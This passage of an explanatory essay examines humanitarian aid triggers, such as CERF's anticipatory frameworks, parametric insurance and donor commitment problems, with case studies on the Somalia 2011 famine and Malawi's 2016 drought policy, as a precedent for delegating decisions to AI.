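# Humanitarian aid triggers as a precedent for delegating consequential decisions to AI

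## What is a humanitarian trigger, and what decision does it delegate?

Humanitarian aid has usually come after a disaster, once assessors have estimated the damage, agencies have appealed for money, and officials have decided who gets how much. Some funds now make part of that decision earlier. They choose a number they can observe, such as forecast rainfall or a count of cholera cases, and promise money if it crosses an agreed threshold. A trigger is a condition agreed in advance which, once met, releases money or starts a planned action. CERF, the United Nations' emergency fund, described one for Fiji in 2024. The fund agreed to pay if the regional forecasting centre expected a Category 4 or 5 cyclone within 250 km of the country, without anyone having to argue at that point that Fiji needed the money.

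Most triggers are published rules like this one, and few contain a model that learned from data. An exception is a trigger in Nigeria that uses Google's flood forecasts. Many triggers depend on complex weather models, but those compute the physics of the atmosphere, and the rule applied to their output is still a number and a threshold. Triggers therefore resemble AI systems mainly in that people delegate a decision to them before knowing the case, and very little in their technology.

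A trigger's index is the measured or modelled quantity it uses as a proxy for need. For example, a fund concerned about damaged roofs and drowned livestock can use wind speed, which forecasters can estimate days before the storm arrives.

Parametric insurance and anticipatory action are related but distinct. Parametric insurance pays when an index crosses a threshold, without anyone assessing actual losses. Under indemnity insurance, by contrast, the insured party proves a loss and the insurer reimburses it. Parametric payouts take days or weeks, while indemnity payouts take months or even years, according to Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan's World Bank chapter, *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*. Anticipatory action is aid given on a forecast, before a predicted shock has its full effect, such as cash before a cyclone or animal feed before a flood.

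Anticipatory action concerns when aid comes, and a trigger concerns how someone decides to send it, so either can occur without the other. In May 2025 the UN fund sent money to South Sudan ahead of forecast floods and outside any formal framework (CERF, 2025), so this was anticipatory action based on officials' judgement. Much parametric insurance has a trigger but pays only after the event. Nikolas Scherer, joint head of the Anticipation Hub, a platform for organisations that practise anticipatory action, describes a cyclone policy for cooperatives in Fiji that combines the two, paying 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the insured sum 24 to 48 hours before landfall and the rest afterwards.

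### From request to payment

The UN fund in these examples is the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a pool of donors' money that the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) manages. CERF endorsed its first anticipatory framework in 2019, for drought in Somalia. The Anticipation Hub's *Table A2. Active frameworks in 2025* (2025) defines a framework as an arrangement that settles triggers, actions, financing and decision-making before any warning arrives. CERF's version follows a fixed sequence of steps, which involve much less human judgement from about halfway through.

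The process starts when the UN's senior official in a country, the Resident and Humanitarian Coordinator, asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, for a framework. The Emergency Relief Coordinator reviews the request with the help of an OCHA working group. Officials have the most discretion at this stage. The considerations CERF lists include the country's exposure to the hazard, the money available, the commitment of staff in the field, and whether anyone can build a workable predictive model. Because of that last consideration, people who live with a hazard that nobody can forecast well may lose their chance of automatic money before any threshold exists.

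If the Emergency Relief Coordinator agrees, the country's coordinator leads the design with OCHA, the other aid agencies in the country, government bodies and partner organisations. According to CERF, they have to agree on four components: a trigger, a list of planned activities, the financing, and a plan for learning from the result. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data does much of the technical work on triggers. It analyses past events, assesses the available forecasts and models, and designs the mechanism. The World Food Programme (WFP) builds its own frameworks. A WFP official interviewed in allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes* called planning "the longest and most detailed part".

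The people who design a trigger make decisions when they choose its thresholds. According to CERF, Haiti's storm framework fires when forecasts show more than 42 mm of rain in 48 hours and winds of at least 64 knots within 230 km of the country. To catch storms that the forecasts underestimate, it also fires if satellite estimates show more than 70 mm of rain and winds exceed 50 knots. If the distance were 250 km instead of 230, the framework would release money for some storms that now bring none.

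Then the Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses the framework, initially for two years. CERF says the time limit caps how long the fund is financially exposed to the commitment. The decision is delegated at this endorsement. Until then, people can dispute any part of the framework. Afterwards, the agreement determines whether a given forecast is grave enough to release money, how much goes out, which agencies receive it and for what work. It also settles in advance whether another country has a better claim on that money that month. The Centre for Disaster Protection, which advises on disaster finance, uses the word "guaranteed" in its definition of pre-arranged financing, and CERF contrasts these commitments with its traditional funding, which it calls "reactive and largely discretionary".

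Monitoring comes next, and staff mostly check values against thresholds; they aren't asked to judge whether people are hungry. Under Afghanistan's drought framework, they check in February whether the seasonal forecast for March to May puts rainfall in any of three northern provinces below a level that occurs about once in 4.2 years. In April, they check a composite drought indicator against a level that occurs about once in 5.2 years. Meeting either threshold is enough to activate the framework. Human judgement still has a limited role in monitoring. In Haiti, for example, the national hydro-meteorological unit confirms the American hurricane centre's track forecast.

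When the index crosses the threshold, the trigger fires and what CERF calls an automated allocation process sends money to projects that CERF has already approved. In 2025 the fund allocated $4 million to Cuba within four minutes and about $6 million to the Philippines within two. In 2024, according to CERF, allocations took 16 minutes for Bangladesh and six for Nepal. A person could confirm a reading in two minutes, but that is far too short to discuss need. These times cover only the allocation, and families get their cash later, after an agency reaches them.

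Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, gives something close to a side-by-side comparison. Haiti and Cuba had storm frameworks. Haiti's fired on 21 October and Cuba's on 24 October, and each country got $4 million days before the storm. Jamaica had no CERF framework. OCHA's analysts, who were watching the storm because of the other two countries, flagged on 23 October that it would be historic for Jamaica, and the fund put the country on a watchlist. Melissa made landfall there on 28 October as the strongest storm ever recorded on the island. Only then did CERF allocate $4 million, through its ordinary rapid-response procedure, and it credits the early analysis with saving several days even so. The sum was the same and the forecasters had seen the danger in time. What Jamaica lacked was a decision already made. (It is one storm, and the three countries differ in many other ways, so it illustrates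 the mechanism and does not measure its benefit.)

After a trigger fires, people take over again. Agencies carry out the plan and, under the learning component, must study how it went. Someone also has to replenish the framework's funds. In mid-November 2025, CERF still listed the storm frameworks for Cuba, Haiti and the Philippines as active, although they had no money left. The cholera framework in the Democratic Republic of the Congo holds $3 million and releases $750,000 each time it fires. It had fired three times that year, leaving one instalment. Designers therefore also have to decide how many times a rule may act before the decision returns to people.

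### Where the number comes from

What the designers delegate, and to whom, depends a good deal on the kind of number they choose. Madhav and colleagues distinguish several kinds, and CERF's frameworks include examples of most of them.

The simplest kind of trigger uses a measured or reported value. The Congolese cholera trigger fires when suspected cases, deaths or incidence in a health zone exceed set levels over three weeks. The people who do the counting exercise the judgement, because a clinic that reports nothing looks the same in the data as one with no patients.

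A calculated index combines measurements by formula. The chapter uses "index" only in this sense, though more broadly any number that feeds a trigger is an index. Examples of calculated indices include Afghanistan's composite drought indicator and the index behind the Vita bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of many deaths at once. The Vita index weights deaths in the general population so that they resemble deaths among the insurer's own customers. People choose these weights, which matter as much as the threshold, though a reader of the contract will notice the threshold first.

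Other triggers depend on a model's output. Nigeria's flood trigger fires if the Global Flood Awareness System predicts a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres a second at one point on the Benue River, or if Google's system predicts at least 1,195 at another. CERF says that using both systems improves accuracy and warning time and protects against the loss of either data source. Under the terms CERF published in 2024, the early phases of Chad's drought framework fired on a forecast of at least a 42.5 per cent risk of below-average rain across a fifth or more of the target area. The designers chose to let the framework pay out at 42.5 per cent, even though a forecast at that level makes a season without the shortfall more likely than not.

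The last kind of trigger is an official declaration. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, launched a $500 million First Response Fund in 2024 that depends on assessments by the World Health Organization (WHO), including its declaration of an international public health emergency. Madhav and colleagues class such triggers as qualitative and are wary of them, because experts and officials make the declarations partly on political grounds. In Gavi's case, a committee waits for the WHO's judgement and then uses its own to make the final decision. This arrangement delegates very little to a rule, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a case of decision by formula.

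### Five qualities, and one that is missing

Madhav and colleagues hold that the parties to a trigger will accept it only if it has five qualities. It should be simple, so that everyone has a sense of when it will pay. It should be transparent, by which they mean that all parties have the same data and can see the calculation. It should be objective, based on factors people can measure reliably and consistently. It should be verifiable, so that someone independent can confirm whether the condition holds. And it should be preagreed, because agreeing beforehand secures the other four qualities and prevents confusion when the trigger is applied.

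These criteria conflict in practice. Nigeria's second river gauge makes the rule more dependable but less simple. Laboratory confirmation makes a case count verifiable, but the chapter notes that the poor and fragile states that stand to gain most from such a trigger often lack laboratories. The World Bank's own Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility combined cumulative cases, deaths, geographic spread, a growth rate and, for some diseases, a confirmation ratio. Each condition has an obvious rationale, but critics attacked the combined trigger for its complexity and for the timing of its payouts during COVID-19.

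The five qualities concern whether people can see and check how a rule works, not whether its index tracks suffering. Suppose a fund agreed to pay Malawi whenever it rained in the capital on the first Monday of March. That rule would be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and preagreed, but it would be useless, because rain on one Monday is a very poor indicator of hunger. A trigger can therefore pass the test of fairness between the parties and still send the money in the wrong year. The chapter addresses the choice of data separately, saying that designers must first establish which parameters correlate with the loss they care about and that they need enough history to know what is normal.

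### An invented example

Designers choose how wrong a trigger may be, and in which direction. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a district had severe drought in 20 of 100 past growing seasons. The fund runs a backtest, which applies a proposed trigger to those seasons to see when it would have fired. It would have fired in 14 of the 20 drought seasons and in 8 of the other 80. That makes 6 missed crises (severe events in which the trigger does not fire) and 8 false alarms (firings that no severe event follows). Suppose the designers judge a missed crisis five times as bad as a false alarm, and assign 5 penalty points to each missed crisis and 1 to each false alarm. The trigger then gets 6 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 38 points. Never acting would miss all 20 droughts and get 100 points. Acting every season would miss none but produce 80 false alarms and get 80 points. By this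 measure, the imperfect trigger does better than either policy that needs no forecast.

Designers can move the threshold while keeping the same forecast. A stricter threshold means the trigger pays out only on worse forecasts, and a looser one means it also pays out on milder ones.

| Policy | Missed crises | False alarms | Firings in 100 seasons | Cost if a missed crisis counts 1 | Cost if it counts 5 | Cost if it counts 10 |
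|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Strict threshold | 11 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 112 |
| Original threshold | 6 | 8 | 22 | 14 | 38 | 68 |
| Loose threshold | 2 | 30 | 48 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| Always act | 0 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Going from the original threshold to the loose one catches 4 more droughts and adds 22 false alarms, or 5.5 false alarms for each extra drought caught. The loose threshold is therefore better than the original only if a missed crisis counts for more than 5.5 false alarms. At a weight of 6, for example, the loose threshold's weighted total of errors is 42, against 44 for the original, while at a weight of 5 the original is slightly better. The strict threshold is best only if a missed crisis counts for less than 1.2 false alarms. To reduce both errors together, the fund would need a better index, because changing the threshold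 reduces one error only by increasing the other.

The weather record supplies the first three columns of numbers, but not the weight. Meteorologists can say how often the trigger would have missed a drought. They have no special authority on how many unneeded payments would be as bad as leaving one district without aid in a drought, and other designers with the same data could defend a different threshold. The weight of 5 is a moral judgement that the designers put into the rule before anyone knows which families will lose out under it.

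A fund may never write down how it weighs missed crises against false alarms. CERF designs its frameworks for shocks that come roughly once in three to five years, and expects each framework to fire about that often. In the invented district, that means between 20 and 33 firings in 100 seasons, and only the original threshold falls in that range. A fund that chose that frequency for budget reasons would have accepted, without discussing it, that a missed crisis is as bad as between 1.2 and 5.5 false alarms.

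The table simplifies in ways that matter for real decisions. It treats every missed crisis as equally bad and leaves out the slower, ordinary aid that may still arrive after a miss. It also assigns no cost to a season without a payout. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes a programme in Turkana, Kenya, that did have such a cost. An eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing, registered 1,300 households, and watched government forecasts for signs of drought or flood. The forecasts never reached the threshold, so no cash went out. The programme still cost roughly $112,000, or about $86 per registered household.

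### How much aid runs on triggers

The Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports 262 active frameworks in 2025, up from 154 the year before, and another 205 in development. Organisations activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million.

The figure for people reached includes those who received only an early warning, whom some organisations would not count, according to the notes to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2025*. Including them can make a large difference. Between January and September 2026 the WFP reached 4.9 million people with warnings and gave assistance ahead of a forecast shock to just over 1.5 million, according to allAfrica's *At COP31, World Food Programme Urges Use of Innovative Finance*. The Hub's notes add that the 262 frameworks were not necessarily all active at the same time,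 and that some have no pre-agreed sum, so the amount depends on the money available. In those cases the rule determines when to act, but people still decide the size of the payment.

CERF is the largest single funder. By mid-November 2025 it had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries, of which $68.65 million was still available for frameworks in force or in development. It had paid out $37.95 million so far that year in ten firings, close to a third of the Hub's worldwide total. Its brochure *Climate Action Account* (2026) gives $133.2 million for 24 climate-related frameworks alone. WAM's *UN launches insurance scheme providing up to $40 million* (2026) reported that OCHA's portfolio stood at $150 million and covered more than five million people by November 2026.

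Pre-arranged financing of every kind, including insurance, makes up less than two per cent of humanitarian aid worldwide, according to allAfrica's *New Platform Aims to Get Money Moving Before Disaster Strikes*. Officials still decide nearly all the rest case by case, and even some of the aid that goes out early. When the 2026 El Niño set in, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, announced in *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026) that CERF was ready to spend up to $100 million on early action and had already allocated more than $20 million for anticipatory action in six countries. Such allocations can come from a trigger or from an official's judgement, so the total doesn't show how often triggers fired.

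If each framework has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of firing in a given year, commitments of $124.7 million should cost between $25 million and $42 million in an average year, so CERF can safely promise more than it holds in cash. This is no longer safe when one climate pattern, such as an El Niño, sets off many triggers together. OCHA therefore bought insurance in November 2026, with Liberty Mutual as lead insurer. The insurance also works by a trigger. WAM reports that if demand for anticipatory money passes an agreed threshold, the insurers add up to $40 million.

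## Why bind the decision before the crisis?

Officials decide nearly all humanitarian aid case by case, which can go badly, as it did in Somalia in 2011. On 20 July the UN declared famine in two southern regions, and in four more over the next two months. In *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, the nutrition network ENN gives a death toll of 258,000.

Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) traces the warnings back to August 2010, when forecasters confirmed La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that tends to bring drought to East Africa. In November they correctly predicted poor rains for the rest of the year. In December a regional working group asked donors and agencies to act before people lost their livelihoods. On 15 March 2011 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, warned of localised famine in southern Somalia if the next rains also failed.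 Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) reports that the network and a unit that monitors Somalia issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings before the famine declaration. By the day of the declaration, donors had given $309 million to the UN's appeal for Somalia. A month later the total was $625 million, so they had given more in that month than in the previous seven.

Aid agencies even had a threshold, since they treat acute malnutrition above 15 per cent as an emergency that calls for a response. In southern Somalia, Oxfam and Save the Children report, the median rate was 16 per cent in August 2010, 25 per cent in January 2011 and 36 per cent in August 2011. Crossing the threshold released no money, because nobody had agreed beforehand to pay when it happened. Donors responded instead to the famine declaration, which was in effect their trigger. People make that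 classification and can bias it. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the scale that agencies share, analysts declare famine only where starvation and death are already evident.

### Why officials waited

Better forecasts would probably not have changed this. Bailey points out that donors had invested in early warning for decades without acting any earlier as a result. He interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems, and concluded that the problem was the incentives of the officials who approve funding. An agency worker said of these officials, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." If an official releases money and the crisis doesn't come, she is visibly responsible for the waste. If she waits and the crisis does come, she shares the blame with every other donor. If she acts and averts a crisis, she can't easily prove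 that there would have been one.

In the invented drought district from the previous section, an official who fears false alarms more than missed crises gives a missed crisis a weight below 1. If that weight is below about 0.22, never acting is the best choice by her own weighting. The people who would go hungry would choose a very different weight, but she isn't accountable to them.

Cost estimates favour acting early. A study that Bailey cites put the cost of early action in a drought at $85 million in Kenya's Wajir district, against $257 million for an emergency response. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. A donor could therefore pay for three false alarms in Wajir, or seven in southern Ethiopia, for about the cost of one emergency response there, or less.

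Long notice can make delay easier. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, compares a tornado warning, which leaves minutes and one obvious choice, with a famine warning, which gives donors months to ask for more data or hope that somebody else will pay. Donors left to their own discretion do sometimes act quickly. They responded much faster to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2003 than to the one in 2000, which Bailey attributes to Ethiopia having become an important ally after the September 11 attacks. They were also fairly quick in the Sahel in 2012, which he attributes mainly to shame about Somalia. In these cases, the speed of the response had little to do with how hungry people were.

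Somalia also had problems other than delay. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) names the war, and the tactics of those fighting it, as the main factor that turned a food crisis into a famine. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the famine areas, and it had banned the World Food Programme and expelled 16 other agencies. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Some analysts think the famine may have been unavoidable even if money had come earlier. Somalia is therefore good evidence that warnings alone don't make donors pay, but weaker evidence that a trigger would have saved the people who died, because someone would still have had to deliver the aid.

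### What donors would like to promise

Economists say that someone has a commitment problem if they would like to promise now to do something that they won't want to do when the time comes. The remedy is pre-commitment, which means binding a later decision now, so that later pressures cannot change it cheaply. Clarke and Wren-Lewis (2016), in *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance*, use a small mathematical model to find three such problems in disaster relief. Each donor in the model wants to maximise the expected value of

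δu(x) − a

Here x is what the recipient has to live on, u(x) is the wellbeing they get from it, a is what this donor pays, and δ is how much the donor cares about the recipient's wellbeing relative to money. An extra dollar does more for someone who has little, so a donor gives until another dollar would no longer be worth it to her. This sets a floor under the recipient's consumption. Having more donors doesn't raise the floor, because each is happy to let the others pay.

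These donors want to help and have no careers to protect. Things can still go wrong.

The first problem is the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people protect themselves too little because they expect a rescue. Suppose a farmer would have 20 to live on after a drought, and donors will always bring him up to 60. If he buys insurance that pays him 30, the donors give 10 instead of 40. He still ends up with 60 and has paid the premium, so he doesn't buy it. To change that, the donors would have to promise a fixed sum and refuse to give more, even if he turned out to be worse off than they expected. The problem arises only when donors are moderately generous. If they are stingy, he does better to insure himself. If they are very generous, even the fixed sum they would choose to promise would be so large that insurance wouldn't be worth its price. This is the least convincing of the three problems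 as an explanation of Somalia, because people there had little reason to count on a rescue.

Misallocation, by contrast, can lead people to protect themselves too much. Donors can't see who suffered a loss, so they rely on an agency whose reports may be mistaken or politically convenient. Suppose 20 households in 100 lose their harvest, and the agency misjudges one in ten of those households and one in ten of the rest. It then reports 18 real losses and 8 false ones, so nearly a third of the aid goes to households that lost nothing. When donors and households expect such errors, donors give less and households spend heavily on protecting themselves, for instance by growing a wider mix of crops than would otherwise be profitable.

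Donors would pay for audits to prevent this, but Clarke and Wren-Lewis prove that they would pay more before a disaster than after it. Beforehand, the prospect of honest allocation would also spare households from buying that expensive protection. After the disaster, households have already paid for it, so an audit is worth less to donors, who are tempted to skip the one they promised.

### When every donor waits

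The third problem is delay. In this part of the model, everyone learns of the disaster at once, and each donor can give now or later. Late aid is less effective, so a donor who waits has to spend κ dollars, where κ is greater than 1, to do what one dollar would have done earlier. Without aid, the recipient consumes x_L. Donors would raise that to x_now if they gave immediately, but only to x_late if they waited, because helping then costs more and they stop at a lower level of consumption.

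Suppose all N donors wait and then split the late bill equally. Each ends up with

δu(x_late) − κ(x_late − x_L)/N

A donor who breaks ranks and gives at once has to pay the whole early bill alone. She ends up with

δu(x_now) − (x_now − x_L)

Waiting is an equilibrium, meaning that no donor gains by changing course alone, if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying through by N and rearranging gives

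N(δ[u(x_late) − u(x_now)] + x_now − x_L) ≥ κ(x_late − x_L)

The term multiplied by N is the early bill a donor avoids by waiting, minus the harm that waiting does to the recipient, as the donor values it. The right-hand side is the whole late bill. If the avoided bill is larger than the harm, waiting is always stable with enough donors, because each donor's share of the late bill shrinks as their number grows, while the cost of going first stays the same.

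Suppose u is the natural logarithm of x, δ = 1 and x_L = 0.2. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 1/x to a donor, so donors who give at once stop when consumption reaches x_now = 1, and donors who give late stop at x_late = 1/κ.

If late aid costs twice as much, x_late is 0.5. The left-hand side is N × (0.8 − 0.693), or about 0.107N, and the right-hand side is 0.6, so waiting is an equilibrium with six or more donors. With exactly six, each donor gets −0.793 by waiting and would get −0.800 by going first, so none goes first. All six giving at once is also an equilibrium, and both the donors, who would each get −0.133, and the recipient would prefer it.

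| Cost of late aid (κ) | Consumption if donors give late | Fewest donors at which waiting is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | none |

At κ = 3 the expression that N multiplies is 0.8 − 1.099, which is negative, so adding donors can't help. One donor would rather pay the whole early bill, for a payoff of −0.8, than wait and get less than −1.099 however many others share the late one. (Clarke and Wren-Lewis print the condition as a minimum value for N, which requires dividing by that expression and is valid only when it is positive.)

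This is a problem for the model, because Clarke and Wren-Lewis quote a ratio of about three for an extreme, slow-onset drought. The ratio was similar in Niger in 2005, where Oxfam and Save the Children report that the World Food Programme's cost per person rose from $7 for its first deliveries in February to $23 by August. With logarithmic wellbeing, the model therefore rules out waiting in the kind of crisis where delay does the most damage. Waiting is impossible for any κ above about 2.7, whatever the values of δ and x_L. It becomes possible with a different formula for wellbeing, u = −1/x, which gives severe hardship more weight. Even late donors then bring the recipient up to 0.58, and waiting at κ = 3 is an equilibrium with 17 or more donors.

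The model explains how well-meaning donors could all wait, but it can't establish that they did in any particular drought. It leaves out the doubts about the forecast and the fear of blame that Bailey's interviewees described. It also assumes that each donor weighs the full extra cost of late aid. An official who will never answer for that cost may act as though κ were much closer to 1, and then two donors are enough for both to wait.

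### Letting an outsider owe the money

A country with strong institutions can sometimes keep its promise without outside help. For other countries, Clarke and Wren-Lewis suggest transferring the risk to an outside party, usually an insurer, which then owes the payout. They consider four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Too little self-protection | Misallocated relief | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors subsidise insurance for recipients | Eases | Eases | Eases |
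| Donors insure themselves | Eases | No clear effect | Eases |
| Relief and private insurance pay on the same trigger | No clear effect | May ease or worsen | No clear effect |
| Donors rely on an index of losses | Eases | May ease or worsen | No clear effect |

Insurance reduces delay because donors can argue over how to split the premium before a disaster, when they have years to do so. Since 2013, for example, several donors have helped pay for Pacific island governments' cyclone and earthquake insurance. When a disaster comes, the insurer owes the money and doesn't have to wait for anyone else. An index alone has no clear effect on delay, which fits the case of Somalia, where malnutrition figures existed but nobody had promised to pay.

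Insurance for recipients can also ease the Samaritan's dilemma, since it settles how much help will come. But a subsidy has to leave people bearing some of the cost of extra risk. An Indian crop insurance programme capped farmers' premiums, so a farmer at the cap saved nothing by reducing his risk, and Clarke and Wren-Lewis think this made the dilemma part of the policy. Donors can also ease the dilemma by insuring themselves. They can then count on money after a large disaster, so they can afford to cut the funds that officials might otherwise spend at will. The model implies that donors may be better off when extra aid is harder to finance, because recipients then know they can't rely on it.

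An insurer that has to pay whenever the relief agency reports a loss has a reason to challenge false reports, so it can help prevent misallocation. India brought private insurers into its public crop scheme in 2010, and according to Clarke and Wren-Lewis this led to significant investment in accurate and timely data. But an insurer may be too willing to reject valid claims, and a sufficiently corrupt relief system could corrupt the insurance too.

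An index makes aid independent of how well people protected themselves, and officials usually find it harder to falsify than a report of losses. But it introduces basis risk, the chance that the index doesn't match people's actual losses. Clarke and Wren-Lewis show that donors troubled by the Samaritan's dilemma would prefer an index only if its basis risk is small enough. They add that a donor might disband the agency that collects loss data, to avoid the temptation to look at the real losses. This would make the donor's promise to follow the index more credible, but would also make it much harder to discover that the index was wrong.

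There is little evidence that these arrangements work in practice as they do in theory. Clarke and Wren-Lewis, in *Financing disaster relief*, concede that many of the benefits "remain untested". Some evidence comes from Mexico's disaster fund, FONDEN, which the World Bank's Laura Boudreau studied in 2016. The Financial Protection Forum's *Increasing Commitment Through Disaster Risk Finance* summarises her findings. In the fund's early years the federal government approved almost every request for money. The share it approved then fell significantly, particularly for events where a measured threshold determined which municipalities qualified. Requests and approvals still rose in presidential election years, and nobody knows how much politics would have influenced them without the fund.

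### The case against binding

A rule contains only what its designers knew when they wrote it. Somalia also supports this objection. UN agencies based their 2011 appeal for $530 million on assessments from September 2010, before the rains failed, and left out the forecasts. Bailey found that they didn't raise the figure as the warnings grew worse, partly because they had only just agreed on it and changing it would have meant another round of negotiation. Although nobody intended the appeal as a commitment device, it held the agencies to an outdated figure until they fully revised it at the end of July, after the famine declaration.

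A better plan would have taken the forecasts into account, as defenders of triggers can point out, but designers can't plan for everything. Locusts can destroy a harvest in a year of good rain, for example, and a rainfall trigger would not release any aid. Officials make mistakes too, but they can change their minds when they learn something new, without waiting for anyone to redesign a rule.

Another objection is that money held for one hazard is unavailable for another. If a fund keeps $10 million for a drought that comes once in five years, the money sits unused in the other four, even though a flood in the next country may go unfunded. CERF reduces this problem by backing many frameworks from a single pool. Clarke and Wren-Lewis, by contrast, suggest making budgets slower and harder to reallocate after a disaster, for example by not allowing donors to move money between countries, to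 stop donors from giving more than they promised. This strengthens the promise but leaves less money for emergencies that no rule covers. Insurance is also expensive, and saving or borrowing seems to cost less in the long run for all but the most extreme disasters.

The people who make a rule can also abandon it. In 2010, 15 British charities set up an emergency fund with £4 million from the UK government and decided among themselves how to spend it. According to Bailey, the fund made its first grants for the drought in the Horn of Africa in February 2011, while the charities' joint public appeal had to wait until July for enough media support. Evaluators found that in slow-onset emergencies the fund was over 20 times faster than the charities' next best source of outside money. The government's own review recommended expanding the fund, but ministers ended their support and replaced it with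 a facility whose final decisions rest with the Secretary of State.

That fund had no numerical trigger. It moved the decision to people further from the politics, who used their judgement. Its record suggests that committing to a formula isn't the only way to act early. The Financial Protection Forum compares rules for disaster finance with independent central banks, which protect interest rates from short-term politics, but central bankers also weigh evidence within an agreed mandate. Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon, whose book *Dull Disasters?* argues for plans that need no further political decision, still want some discretionary backup for when the rules fail.

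### A contract and a stated intention

Whether a donor's or an AI developer's promise is binding depends on the consequences of breaking it. After the 2011 famine, leaders in the region pledged to end drought emergencies by 2022. Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous Delay 2* describes the later commitment to anticipatory action as "half-hearted" and reports that help again came too late. A pledge like the leaders' states a goal, but no family or aid agency can use it to claim a particular sum on a particular day.

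A parametric insurance contract gives the insured party an enforceable claim to the payout. The insurer has already accepted a premium, so once the trigger fires it owes the agreed sum, even if it no longer wants to pay.

Many humanitarian triggers fall between these two. Once a CERF trigger fires, somebody would have to deliberately stop the payment, whereas under the ordinary procedure officials can delay it by doing nothing. But CERF both makes the promise and pays the money. Its commitment is much firmer than a pledge, though it lacks the outside debtor that Clarke and Wren-Lewis's remedy relies on.

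Setting money aside isn't enough if nobody has decided exactly when to release it. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme, which gives cash and food to about 7.6 million people, had a contingency budget and a larger risk-financing mechanism for bad years. The programme helped keep vulnerable households from destitution in 2011, but the larger mechanism began paying only in September, two months after the famine declaration in neighbouring Somalia.

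A trigger can also be useful without binding anyone. Oxfam and Save the Children want governments, donors and agencies to agree on common triggers, which they see as a tool for pressing donors to act. They don't expect the triggers to make the response automatic. A donor can still decide not to pay, but the trigger sets a date on which it should have responded, which makes delay harder to excuse.

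## How does an index fail when nobody manipulates it?

A donor who commits to an index promises to act on a number, whatever is happening to the people affected. Basis risk is the danger that the index won't match their actual situation, so that it misses a crisis or raises a false alarm. But not every drought without a payment is an example of basis risk. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which Britain's aid department commissioned, points out that a drought too mild to reach the agreed threshold should bring no payment.

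Sometimes the designers choose a proxy that leaves out part of the harm. A rainfall index, for example, misses damage from locusts and other pests. A crop insurance programme in Zambia has also offered cover based on a random sample of harvested plots, according to IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University. Sampling captures losses from any cause, but it costs more and takes longer.

Even with a good proxy, the model behind the index may be wrong. To estimate maize losses from rainfall, modellers have to assume when farmers sow, how much water the soil holds and how long the crop takes to ripen. An error in any of these assumptions can change the payout.

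Coarse data can hide a disaster too. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an early scheme in which Malawi's government bought drought cover based on average rainfall across the whole country. It never paid out in four years, despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere to keep the average up. If half a country gets 50 per cent of its normal rain and the other half gets 130 per cent, the average is 90 per cent, which looks harmless.

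An index that was accurate when designers calibrated it can be wrong a few years later because farmers, markets or the climate have changed.

### Malawi's drought policy

All four of these sources may have contributed to what happened in Malawi in 2016. African Risk Capacity (ARC) is an African Union agency, founded in 2012, whose insurance company sells drought policies to governments. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop got enough water over the season. Where it didn't, the model uses data on local people's vulnerability to estimate how many the drought has affected, and then the cost of helping them. The policy pays if that cost exceeds an agreed threshold.

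For the 2015/16 season, Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. According to Reeves, the threshold was 1.39 million people affected and a response cost of $58.58 million. He calculates that, above this threshold, the policy covered about 27 per cent of the modelled cost, up to a maximum payout of $30 million.

The rains started late that season. Dry spells and unusual heat followed, and ARC's mid-season report estimated that the drought would affect 4 million people. Then it rained heavily for several weeks, and the estimate fell to 20,594. Malawian officials and technical experts could see ruined crops, and in April 2016 they refused to sign the end-of-season report. The president declared a state of emergency the same month. In May the national committee that assesses food needs, working with UN agencies and charities, found that 6.5 million people would need food aid over the following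 year. It later raised the figure to 6.7 million, in a country of about 17 million. The committee judged the south to be the worst-hit region, but all 20,594 people in the model's estimate were in two central districts.

ARC and the officials soon inspected fields in three districts. ARC then brought in researchers from a Malawian university, who studied five districts in May and surveyed the whole country in August and September. They found that many farmers were growing a different kind of maize from the one in the model. When ARC corrected the model's crop and ran it again, the estimate rose to about 2 million people. ARC amended the policy and on 14 November announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

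The insurance money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August. The government and the UN had estimated that the whole response would cost $395 million, so the payout covered about 2 per cent of it.

### Was it the maize?

African Risk Capacity (2016) attributes the failure to one outdated assumption. The model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but in recent years farmers had shifted to a variety that takes 90. A three-week dry spell struck while the fast-ripening maize was flowering, and later rain couldn't save it. In the model, the slower crop still had time to recover. ARC also checked the satellite rainfall data against Malawi's own gauges, found that they agreed, and concluded that the model was sound apart from the one wrong input.

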